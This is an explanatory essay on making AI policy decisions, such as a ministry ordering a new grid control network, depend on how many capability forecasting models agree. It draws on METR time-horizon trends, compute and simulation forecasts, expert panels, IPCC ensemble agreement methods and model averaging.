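# Tying AI policy to agreement among capability forecasting models

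## The decision and the proposed rule

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rests partly on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Those forecasts come from many methods with different assumptions, and they often disagree. Policymakers can still use them by tying a measure to a set of forecasting models, so that it takes effect only when enough of the models agree that a certain ability is likely by a certain date. The idea comes from decision theory, climate science and insurance. Its application to AI is recent and still mostly a proposal.

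A ministry responsible for a country's power grid might have to decide now whether to order a new control network. Its engineers have already designed the network, which would take 18 months to build. The grid needs it only if AI systems become able to break into a well-defended control network and stay there without human help. In this example, no AI system can do this yet.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the risks of acting too late and too early in AI policy generally. A government that acts too late may face dangerous AI abilities without safeguards. One that acts too early takes money and staff away from present problems, and badly designed rules can burden small firms more than large ones. People tend to underweight the harms of acting early because they are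 diffuse and slow to appear, while a failure to prepare is obvious. The review also warns that appeals to catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any precautionary spending. The ministry therefore can't settle its choice by appealing to caution alone.

### What a capability forecast is

Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety frameworks under which they adopt stricter protections once an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability. This approach suits protections a firm can switch on quickly, but not the ministry's situation. If the ministry orders the network on the day an AI system first passes the relevant test, the grid stays exposed for the next 18 months, and the ability may have existed inside a developer's laboratory for some time before the test.

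So the ministry needs a capability forecast, an estimate of how likely it is that some AI system will have a given ability by a given date. Here, a capability model is any explicit method of producing that forecast, such as a trend line, a computer simulation or a panel of experts.

Forecasting harm requires more than forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, treat the abilities of AI systems as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. To estimate the expected loss from cyberattacks, a modeller also has to estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ability appears within two years, and a 10% chance that, if it does, someone uses it against this grid in that time. The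 chance of such an attack is then 5%, so an official who treated the 50% as the chance of an attack would overstate the danger tenfold.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when an ability first exists, when people use it widely and when it changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The review favours basing security measures on when an ability first exists, because an AI system that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. However, practical barriers may keep an ability from doing damage for years, so a ministry that bases its order on the ability alone will sometimes build security measures it did not need.

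### Uncertainty about parameters and about structure

If everyone accepted a single probability, the rest would be arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost of the new network and *L* the loss it would prevent, on average, if the ability arrives. (*L* already allows for the chance that nobody attacks.) Ordering is worthwhile when the probability *p* of the ability satisfies

*p* × *L* > *c*, that is, *p* > *c* / *L*.

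With a cost of 200 million and a preventable loss of 1 billion, the break-even probability is 20%. The ministry would therefore like to know whether *p* is above or below 20%, though this calculation leaves out the option of ordering later.

Nobody can supply a *p* that all the parties accept. Planners call this deep uncertainty. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the term loosely for situations in which decision makers lack complete information about, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of important events, the actions open to them, the outcomes of those actions or the value of the outcomes. A roulette player is also uncertain, but knows the slots on the wheel and the odds. The ministry's main difficulty is with the probabilities and the models that produce them.

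Defining terms resolves some of the disagreement about AI, but much of it remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave it 30%.

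Two kinds of uncertainty are mixed together here. One is about the value of a parameter inside a model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, in hours a human professional would need. According to Sarma and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the later data suggested a faster pace. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into the control network corresponds to tasks eight times as long as AI systems manage today, or three doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, the ability arrives in 21 months, three months after a network ordered today would be ready. If each takes four months, it arrives in 12 months, six months before the network could be finished.

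The other sort concerns structure, or whether this trend is the right thing to extend. Progress may stall or jump, and success at long tasks in a test may be a poor guide to success against defenders who fight back. Other forecasters do not start from task length. Some estimate when the computing power available for AI will match that of the human brain, and others simulate a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Changing the doubling time of a trend line does not reproduce either approach.

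Hurricane forecasting is an unusually clear case of structural disagreement. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes 13 models that the firm Risk Management Solutions combines to predict how often hurricanes will strike the United States. Some are based on the theory that the quiet years of the 1970s and 1980s were one phase of a recurring natural cycle in the Atlantic. Others are based on the theory that those years were caused by cooling from particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, so a quiet phase need not return. These models forecast more landfalls. The two theories are incompatible, and tuning the parameters of a model based on one will not produce a model based on the other.

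Uncertainty about parameters can matter as much as uncertainty about a model's structure. In models that compare AI with the brain, estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions about biological efficiency can shift the forecast by decades. The distinction matters in practice because a modeller can express uncertainty about a parameter by widening the range of results from a single model. That range doesn't reflect uncertainty about structure, since every result in it assumes the same structure, so the ministry needs several models to see how much the forecast depends on structure.

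### The rule in its simplest form

A set of capability models that answer the same question is an ensemble. The proposed rule is to act if at least a set share of the models in the ensemble put the probability of the ability above a set level. In symbols, let *N* be the number of models, *p*ᵢ the probability from model *i*, *p*\* the level and *s* the share. The ministry orders the network if

(number of models with *p*ᵢ > *p*\*) / *N* ≥ *s*.

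The share *s* is the agreement threshold. The probabilities also need a time horizon. If the ministry reconsiders the question every six months, putting off the order today means no new network for at least 24 months, so it would use each model's probability that the ability will exist within 24 months.

The level *p*\* reflects costs and is 20% for the ministry, as calculated above. The share *s* reflects how much support the ministry wants for the claim that the probability is above that level.

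Suppose the ministry sets *s* at 60% and has ten models. If all ten put the probability at 30%, the rule is met and the ministry orders. If three models give 93% and seven give 3%, only three in ten clear the level, so it does not order. The average is 30% in both cases, so a ministry that went by the average would order both times. Roussos and colleagues' main complaint against averaging is that very different sets of results can have the same average, so the decision ignores the spread, which is itself evidence about the state of the science.

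A count also loses information, because it treats a forecast of 93% the same as one of 21%. If the three models with alarming forecasts are the accurate ones, the ministry has made a very bad decision, and the rule gives it no way to find out. The ability may still be likely when a count fails, since a failed count means only that too few models support the claim that it is likely enough.

The rule's effect depends heavily on *s*. If *s* is 100%, the ministry waits for unanimity. Sarma and colleagues reject waiting for consensus as "not viable", since the disagreement may last until events resolve it. If one model is enough, the ministry follows whichever model is most alarming. The same review comes close to this for security policy, advising governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. It argues that being caught unprepared is far worse than setting up AI evaluation too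 early. This is persuasive for a team of evaluators, who are fairly cheap and useful in any case, but much less so for rebuilding a grid's control network. A one-model threshold would also let anyone who got an extreme model admitted to the ensemble trigger the order.

### Where the idea comes from

Insurers met this problem early because they must set a price for rare disasters. The British regulator requires them to limit their risk of failure to once in 200 years, but usable hurricane records cover at most 120 years. Insurers usually take a weighted average of the models. Roussos and colleagues report that insurers distrust the result and multiply it by a factor greater than one, which managers choose without any principled method. Roussos and colleagues propose the confidence approach instead, which requires better-supported probabilities for weightier decisions. Bradley (2025), in *Catastrophe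 insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, adds that existing theories take the set of projections behind a decision as given, although the decision maker has to work out how large it should be. The ministry likewise has to work out the size of its ensemble.

Climate scientists also work with ensembles, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses their research, draws together results from many independently developed models. Planning under deep uncertainty usually starts with the decision. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply that started with the existing reservoirs and a target, a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, rather than a detailed climate prediction. It then worked backwards to the combinations of rainfall and temperature under which the reservoirs would miss the target, so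 climate scientists had only two states to assess, too dry and wet enough. The ministry likewise needs only the chance that one ability exists by one date, not a full account of the future of AI. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that when uncertainty is deep, advice built on predictions can itself undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He favours using many models to look for measures that perform well across many futures, which is the aim of robust decision making.

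Researchers on AI risk began to recommend ensembles in 2026, starting with Jackson and colleagues after a workshop with 22 experts. Their recommendation is for risk models, which cover the whole path from capability to harm, and they list how to combine the models' outputs as an unsolved problem. They do not propose a vote with a threshold. Applying their recommendation to capability models and tying policy to the result goes beyond what they recommend.

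Sarma and colleagues would probably be wary of that step. They caution against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The objection has less force against a rule that names one ability and one measure than against a general alarm about AI progress, though the ability must still be defined beforehand. Under a milder version of the rule, a ministry could commit to reopening the decision when the models in the ensemble agree, without committing to a particular answer. The review similarly calls for explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems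 completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

In either version, the ministry must still word the question and choose the models. The wording matters because forecasts with different dates don't necessarily conflict. An expert survey has a median date of 2047 and a forecasting website has one of about 2033, but the website sets a lower bar for what counts as human-level AI. The ministry must also decide how to measure agreement, whether by counting the models that agree or in some other way, and how to account for errors that the models share. Forecasters read one another and use the same data, so ten models may carry only as much information as three or four independent ones. It must then judge how much confidence to require for an 18-month building project compared with a cheap measure such as a reporting duty, and decide what the policy does by default when the agreement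 threshold is not met. Finally, it must draft rules for who runs the models, how often they are run, and who may add one to the list.

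## Choosing the question and collecting the models

Counting the models that agree makes sense only if they all forecast the same outcome. The ministry's worry about a break-in to its control network is still too vague to define that outcome. Two officials could watch the same test and disagree about whether an AI system had passed.

### Fixing the question

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of work, show how a vague question creates false disagreement. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and compare two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". A ministry that entered both medians in its ensemble would record a 69-year disagreement between two models, although both medians came from the same survey.

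Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. In their summary, they attribute it to the difference between an ability and its use, since full automation also requires firms to put the machines to work. Elsewhere they treat it as a framing effect, where experts answer similar questions differently because of the wording. That would be more troubling, because a ministry can't correct for it by reading the definitions carefully. They report that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even within one definition. In one place in their review, they describe high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard.

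A usable question names an ability, a reliability level, a date and a way to settle the answer.

The question has to specify which tasks will measure the ability. Giving only their length, such as "tasks that take a person four to eight hours", isn't enough, because AI systems can do well on one set of tasks and poorly on another of similar length. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) notes that by May 2026 the best AI system could complete METR's test tasks of about 16 hours with a 50% success rate. Yet *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents succeeded at only 35% of its own research tasks of four to eight hours. METR's tasks were self-contained and a computer could score them, while real research is messier and more varied. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for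 the software that runs finished AI systems.

METR has since widened its tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). One new task asked AI systems to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ministry's task is partly verifiable, since anyone can check whether an intruder got in, but it also requires the intruder to make judgments while people are trying to stop it.

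Reliability changes the answer just as much. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI system Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time but only 27-minute tasks 80% of the time, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first task length is nearly eleven times the second. Marcus objects that success half the time is not reliable performance, and he is right about an employer who wants to hand over work. But an attacker needs much less reliability. If an AI system can break into one network in ten, an attacker who tries 20 networks has an 88% chance of entering at least one, assuming the outcomes are independent.

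Repeated attempts on a single network help less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near the limit of its ability, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The ministry owns one network and might settle on two successes in ten attempts.

The date comes from the ministry's timetable, which gives 24 months. The question should also state whether an AI system counts once it exists inside a laboratory or only once outsiders can use it.

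Settling the answer is harder, because AI systems can become too capable for existing tests to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this AI system had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. If the ministry had asked whether the figure exceeded 24 hours, nobody could have given a clear answer. METR also skips some AI systems and sometimes changes its tasks. The question should therefore specify the tester, the version of the test and which estimate counts, and state what happens if nobody runs the test.

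The ministry might end up with this wording: *Within 24 months, will any AI system, released or not, take control of a full replica of the grid's network, with a professional team defending it, and hold it for seven days without human help, in at least two of ten attempts run by the national cybersecurity agency?*

Some published forecasts are also conditional. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest forecast from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. The ministry can't assume that, so it has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of the ability arriving without a slowdown. If the ministry puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%, and the chance of the ability arriving despite one at 20%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

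### Extending the trend in task length

The simplest capability model extends a trend line. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, times them, and then runs AI systems on the same tasks. For each AI system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is that AI system's time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system takes to do them, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do.

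METR plots these horizons against release dates. It found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

and it reaches a required length *H*\* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 4.8 hours. Over the 13 months to the end of 2026, a seven-month doubling time would raise the best horizon to about 17 hours, and a four-month doubling time would raise it to about 46 hours. Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast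 was much too conservative.

The doubling time depends heavily on which years go into the calculation. METR's March 2025 paper, which introduced the measure, gave 207 days. In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and gave three values, one for each of three starting dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised two AI Futures Project members' estimates of the current doubling time, which they had put at 5.5 months. The last column shows how long the ministry would have if the ability were three doublings away, as in the earlier illustration.

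| Estimate | Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 20 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Full series from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 months |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 13 months |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 9 months |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Judgment of current rate | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 13.5 months |
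| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Judgment of current rate | 4 months | 8-fold | 12 months |

METR's January values predate a correction it made in March. In November, Newsroom America also reported four months for the plot METR had just updated. A long data window gives a steadier estimate but misses a recent change of pace, while a short one includes few AI systems. The ministry has the 18 months it needs only under the two slowest estimates in the table.

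The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't explain the recent speed-up, which came after the best systems had passed the easier range. On Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every 3.4 months. Even if the February 2026 horizon was only about 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time was less than five months.

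A bigger weakness for the ministry is that somebody has to decide what task length corresponds to the ability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and that very few of them punish mistakes, whereas people defending a network try to punish them. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will soon replace large numbers of workers or pose serious risks. That goes too far for software work, where METR has tested successive AI systems on comparable tasks, but using those results to predict performance against a defended grid is guesswork.

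In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how large such a gap can be. He finds that at 80% success, AI systems handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the ability by about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If so, a fixed delay is too short.

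### Indices, computing power and simulated research

The research institute Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from the scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks, estimating together how hard each benchmark is and how capable each system is. Each system gets a single number, which depends less on any one benchmark because it combines many. A forecaster can extend the trend in these numbers, but has to convert the result to predict a particular ability. Naam reports that each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has coincided with a rise of about five index points, so an index that rose by 15 points a year would imply a doubling every four months.

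The main weakness of Epoch AI's index is its scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A straight line on the index might then result from how Epoch AI built the scale, and extending the line assumes that the next ten points will represent the same gain in capability as the last ten.

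Forecasters paid more attention to computing power before they had data on long tasks. Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to project when developers would have that much available to train an AI system. Its median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of model, with newer data on spending and efficiency, now gives dates around 2030. The model assumes that matching the brain's computing capacity is enough to match its abilities, which nobody has shown. Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Davidson built the model mainly to estimate how quickly AI would go from slightly accelerating research to replacing human researchers. Its output depends mostly on how fast AI can automate research tasks, which was what people knew least about.

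The AI Futures Project simulates the same loop in more detail. Its AI Futures Model originally used METR's horizons to set the computing power needed for an automated coder, an AI system that a developer would rather keep than its human software engineers. The simulation runs many times with different parameters to produce a range of dates. Some of the inputs are judgments. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. They preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

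The simulation then badly underestimated the acceleration. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues translated into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

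They responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The term roughly means an AI system good enough for a developer to do without human researchers. Runs that also matched a slower pace in May 2026 gave later dates, and several simpler extrapolations in the same forecast gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves caution because it comes from a small fraction of runs that were unlikely under the model, and those runs may match the data for the wrong reasons. The data used to filter the runs are also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

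### Panels and prediction platforms

The ministry can ask an expert panel its exact question and get a probability, without needing a trend or a conversion. Members can also account for defenders who fight back or a possible stall in progress, which a trend line leaves out. The weakness is that the experts' judgments may be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency, for which the evidence is thin, to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when the question is asked. They also note that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to answer. Opinions can also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the median survey forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

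Panels may also include superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to questions about AI. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

Prediction platforms collect forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Metaculus scores its users for accuracy, while prediction markets let them trade on the outcome. Forecasts on both change faster in response to news than annual surveys do. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033. A platform needs a question it can settle, which is why the Metaculus question sets a low bar for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this biases its dates early. The bias disappears if the narrow target is the one the policy needs, as it would be for the ministry. Anyone with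 enough money can manipulate a market with few traders. A firm hoping to win the contract for a 200 million network could afford to push up the market price.

### From dates to a probability

The rule requires a probability for the next 24 months, while many capability models give a range of dates. If *F*(*t*) is a model's probability that the ability arrives within *t* months, the ministry needs *F*(24) rather than the median. Suppose one model has a median of 30 months and a narrow range, with a 10% probability of arrival within 24 months. Another has a median of 60 months and a wide range, with a 22% probability of arrival within 24 months. At the ministry's 20% level, only the second model supports ordering the network, even though its median is later.

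Old forecasts need an adjustment. If the ability hasn't arrived by now, the probability that a model gave to earlier dates no longer counts, and the ministry should use

(*F*(deadline) − *F*(now)) / (1 − *F*(now)).

If a year-old forecast gave a 10% chance of the capability arriving by today and a 40% chance by the deadline, and it hasn't arrived, the chance of it arriving by the deadline is now 30/90, or 33%. This is only the minimum correction, since new evidence about the pace of progress may also have emerged during the year.

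A trend line gives a single date unless someone puts ranges on its inputs. Suppose the ministry's engineers think the ability is three, five or seven doublings away, each equally likely. With a four-month doubling time, it arrives after 12, 20 or 28 months, so the probability of arrival within 24 months is two in three. With a seven-month doubling time, it arrives after 21, 35 or 49 months, and the probability is one in three. Both probabilities are above the 20% level. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that success on test tasks carries over to a defended network. If it doesn't carry over, the ability won't arrive in time. The probabilities then fall to 33% and 17%, so only the one based on the four-month doubling time is still above 20%.

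This step hides some real disagreements. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under". A rule with a 20% threshold would count them as agreeing.

### Which models to admit

The ministry should choose its models by how they work, before it knows what each one implies for the order. A model has to give a probability for the question as worded, or come with a written method for converting its output into one, which others can dispute. Outsiders should be able to check the model, which requires publishing the code and inputs for a simulation, or the question wording, how members were selected and their individual answers for a panel. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated the models of Cotra or Davidson, so strictly requiring independent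 replication would exclude much of the field. The ministry could admit such models provisionally and pay someone to look for flaws in them.

The ministry should include a model whose inputs have since proved wrong only in its updated form. It can leave out the 2020 version of Biological Anchors for that reason, but not because the model gave a date of 2050. A ministry that removes models for their conclusions decides the vote in advance. Suppose five of ten models put the probability above 20%. With a 60% agreement threshold, the ministry doesn't issue the order. If officials drop three sceptical models as out of touch, five of the remaining seven are above 20%, or 71%, and the order goes through without any new evidence. If they instead drop three of the models above 20%, only two of the remaining seven are above it.

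Sceptics can be left out even if nobody excludes them, because people who expect current methods to reach a limit seldom build simulations of it. Sarma and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and that it could take much longer, but he did not give a probability for any particular deadline. An ensemble of published models will therefore over-represent people who extend trends, and the ministry has to ask sceptics for numbers or build a model in which progress stalls. Economists who expect slow economic change are not sceptics in this sense, since they may still accept early dates for the abilities.

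Popularity is also a poor guide to accuracy. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI systems automating AI research within a few years. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI systems can do by a factor of more than 100. A ministry that had excluded either the scenario or its critics in 2025 would have lost a view that later evidence partly supported. The ministry should publish the models it rejects, its reasons for rejecting them, and the result of the count with them included.

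## Measuring how far the models agree

After fixing its question and choosing its models, the ministry still has to decide what the models must agree on. Two models can both show a growing danger, or support the same protective measure, while giving very different probabilities for the ability itself.

### Four things to agree about

The table gives invented forecasts from five models. It also includes a cheaper option, a manual fallback that would let crews run the substations if they lost the control network. The fallback costs 30 million and would prevent 300 million of the loss, so it beats doing nothing when the probability is above 30/300, or 10%.

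| Model | Probability a year ago | Probability now | Has it risen? | Does the fallback beat doing nothing? | Is it above 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40% | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trend line | 35% | 55% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability index | 10% | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prediction platform | 11% | 14% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert panel | 6% | 8% | Yes | No | No |
| Share answering yes | | | 100% | 80% | 40% |

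With an agreement threshold of 60%, the models in this ensemble agree on the direction of change and on ranking the fallback above doing nothing, but not on the level that would justify the new network. Their forecasts of the probability itself run from 8% to 70%, which fails any sensible test of agreement.

Agreement on the direction of change is the weakest of these claims, and sometimes it provides almost no information. Each forecast covers the next 24 months, so a model that predicts the ability will arrive in 2035 will give a higher probability each year as 2035 approaches, even if nothing surprising happens. Comparing forecasts for one fixed deadline avoids this problem.

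Agreement on a ranking is usually easier to reach than agreement on a particular level, but how easy depends on the options being ranked. If the gains depend only on whether the ability arrives, the choice between two options depends on whether the probability of arrival is above or below a break-even value. The fallback does well in the table because its break-even of 10% is below most of the forecasts. If it cost 50 million, the break-even would be 17%, and only two of the five models would give a forecast high enough to justify it.

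Agreement on the probability itself is the most demanding kind, and it needs a tolerance, such as ten percentage points. Even forecasts that agree this closely may not agree on a level. Five forecasts between 18% and 22%, for example, could split three to two over the 20% line. The split in the table matters a great deal, but this one would matter little, because near the break-even point the ministry expects to gain or lose only about 20 million by ordering.

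### The IPCC's agreement marks

Climate scientists have used tests like these for years. The Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 2021, contains maps of projected changes in temperature, rainfall and other quantities, averaged over many climate models. Lines drawn over the colours mark where the average is unreliable. The report's *Atlas* chapter gives two methods for placing these lines.

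The simple approach considers only whether the models agree on the direction of change. Where at least 80% of them agree, for instance that rainfall will increase, the map shows plain colour. Elsewhere, diagonal lines cover the colour.

The advanced approach also asks whether the change is larger than natural variability. For each model, the change must exceed

√2 × 1.645 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in a simulation of the climate before industrialisation. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 90% confidence level. The √2 allows for the fact that a change is the difference between two averages, both of which vary. Together they require a change of about 2.3 standard deviations.

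A place then falls into one of three categories. If at least 66% of the models show a change beyond natural variability and at least 80% of all the models agree on its sign, the change is robust and the colour stays clear. If at least 66% show such a change but fewer than 80% of all the models agree on the sign, the signals conflict and the map shows crossed lines. If fewer than 66% show such a change, diagonal lines mark "no change or no robust signal". For the 45-model ensemble behind one of the IPCC's published maps, the two thresholds are 30 and 36 models.

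The separate category for conflict corrects a fault in the panel's previous report. One method in that report hatched every place where the average change was small. Places where the models agreed that little would happen got the same hatching as places where they projected large changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. A planner would want to treat the two very differently.

The percentages are partly conventions. According to the IPCC, the chapter's authors thought 90% agreement on sign was too strict for rainfall, and they avoided 66% because it would communicate weak confidence. Regional studies already used 80%, partly because their ensembles were small. The authors also counted every model equally, which they call "model democracy", because adjusting for shared components is still difficult. They expected the 80% threshold to reduce the effect of those components.

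These marks help people read a map. They don't put any measure into effect, and diagonal lines over a place don't show that it is safe. Whether a change counts as robust also depends on the size of the area. In an IPCC analysis of South Asia, the projected change in the heaviest five-day rainfall late this century is not robust in individual grid boxes, the small squares that make up the map, but it is robust over the region as a whole because local variability partly averages out. The ministry's question is narrow in the same way. Its models may disagree about whether one defended network will be broken into within 24 months and still agree that AI systems are getting better at hacking.

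The variability test would change the reading of the table above. Nobody can run a simulation of AI progress without AI development, but the ministry could measure how far each model's forecast usually moves between updates. Suppose the usual movement is five points. The forecasts from the simulation, the trend line and the capability index rose by more than that, but the platform's rose by only three points and the panel's by two. Only 60% of the models therefore exceed the usual movement, short of the 66% that the IPCC's advanced test requires, so the ensemble has no robust signal even though all five models agree on direction.

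### Averages and weights

A count discards the size of each forecast. Averaging keeps it, but the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of the five forecasts is 33%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the odds and takes the fifth root, gives 27%. The median is 16%. The ministry would order the network if it used either mean, but not if it used the median.

None of the five models gives a probability near the 33% average, so the average hides how far apart they are. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* adds that people who plan for extreme events need to know the shape of the whole distribution. Under standard expected-utility theory, a decision maker chooses the option with the best probability-weighted result. That calculation uses only the averaged probability, so the spread among the models doesn't affect the choice.

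There is a good argument for averaging when the ministry has grounds for the weights, but equal weights often mean only that nobody knows which model is better. If the ministry does consider the five models equally likely to be right, its own probability is 32.6%, and ordering the network has an expected gain of 0.326 × 1,000 − 200 = 126 million. By following the count, it would give up that gain because three models fall below the threshold.

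Past accuracy is an obvious source of better weights. Modellers test hurricane models by hindcasting, or using them to reproduce parts of the historical record not already used in the models. The standard database for the United States Atlantic coast holds about 300 storms, only a third of them major hurricanes, and each region has far fewer.

Choosing a scoring rule is also difficult, because experts disagree about which to use. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology lists more than 50 scoring rules and related techniques for judging forecasts. The popular Brier score takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% both score zero to three decimal places, although one is ten times the other. Choosing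 a rule involves deciding which errors matter most, so the ministry would face much the same disagreement among experts it had hoped to settle with the weights.

Bayesian model averaging derives the weights from probability theory. Each model starts with a prior weight *w*ᵢ. After an event, its new weight is

*w*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ / (sum of *w* × *q* over all the models),

where *q*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The combined forecast is the average under the new weights.

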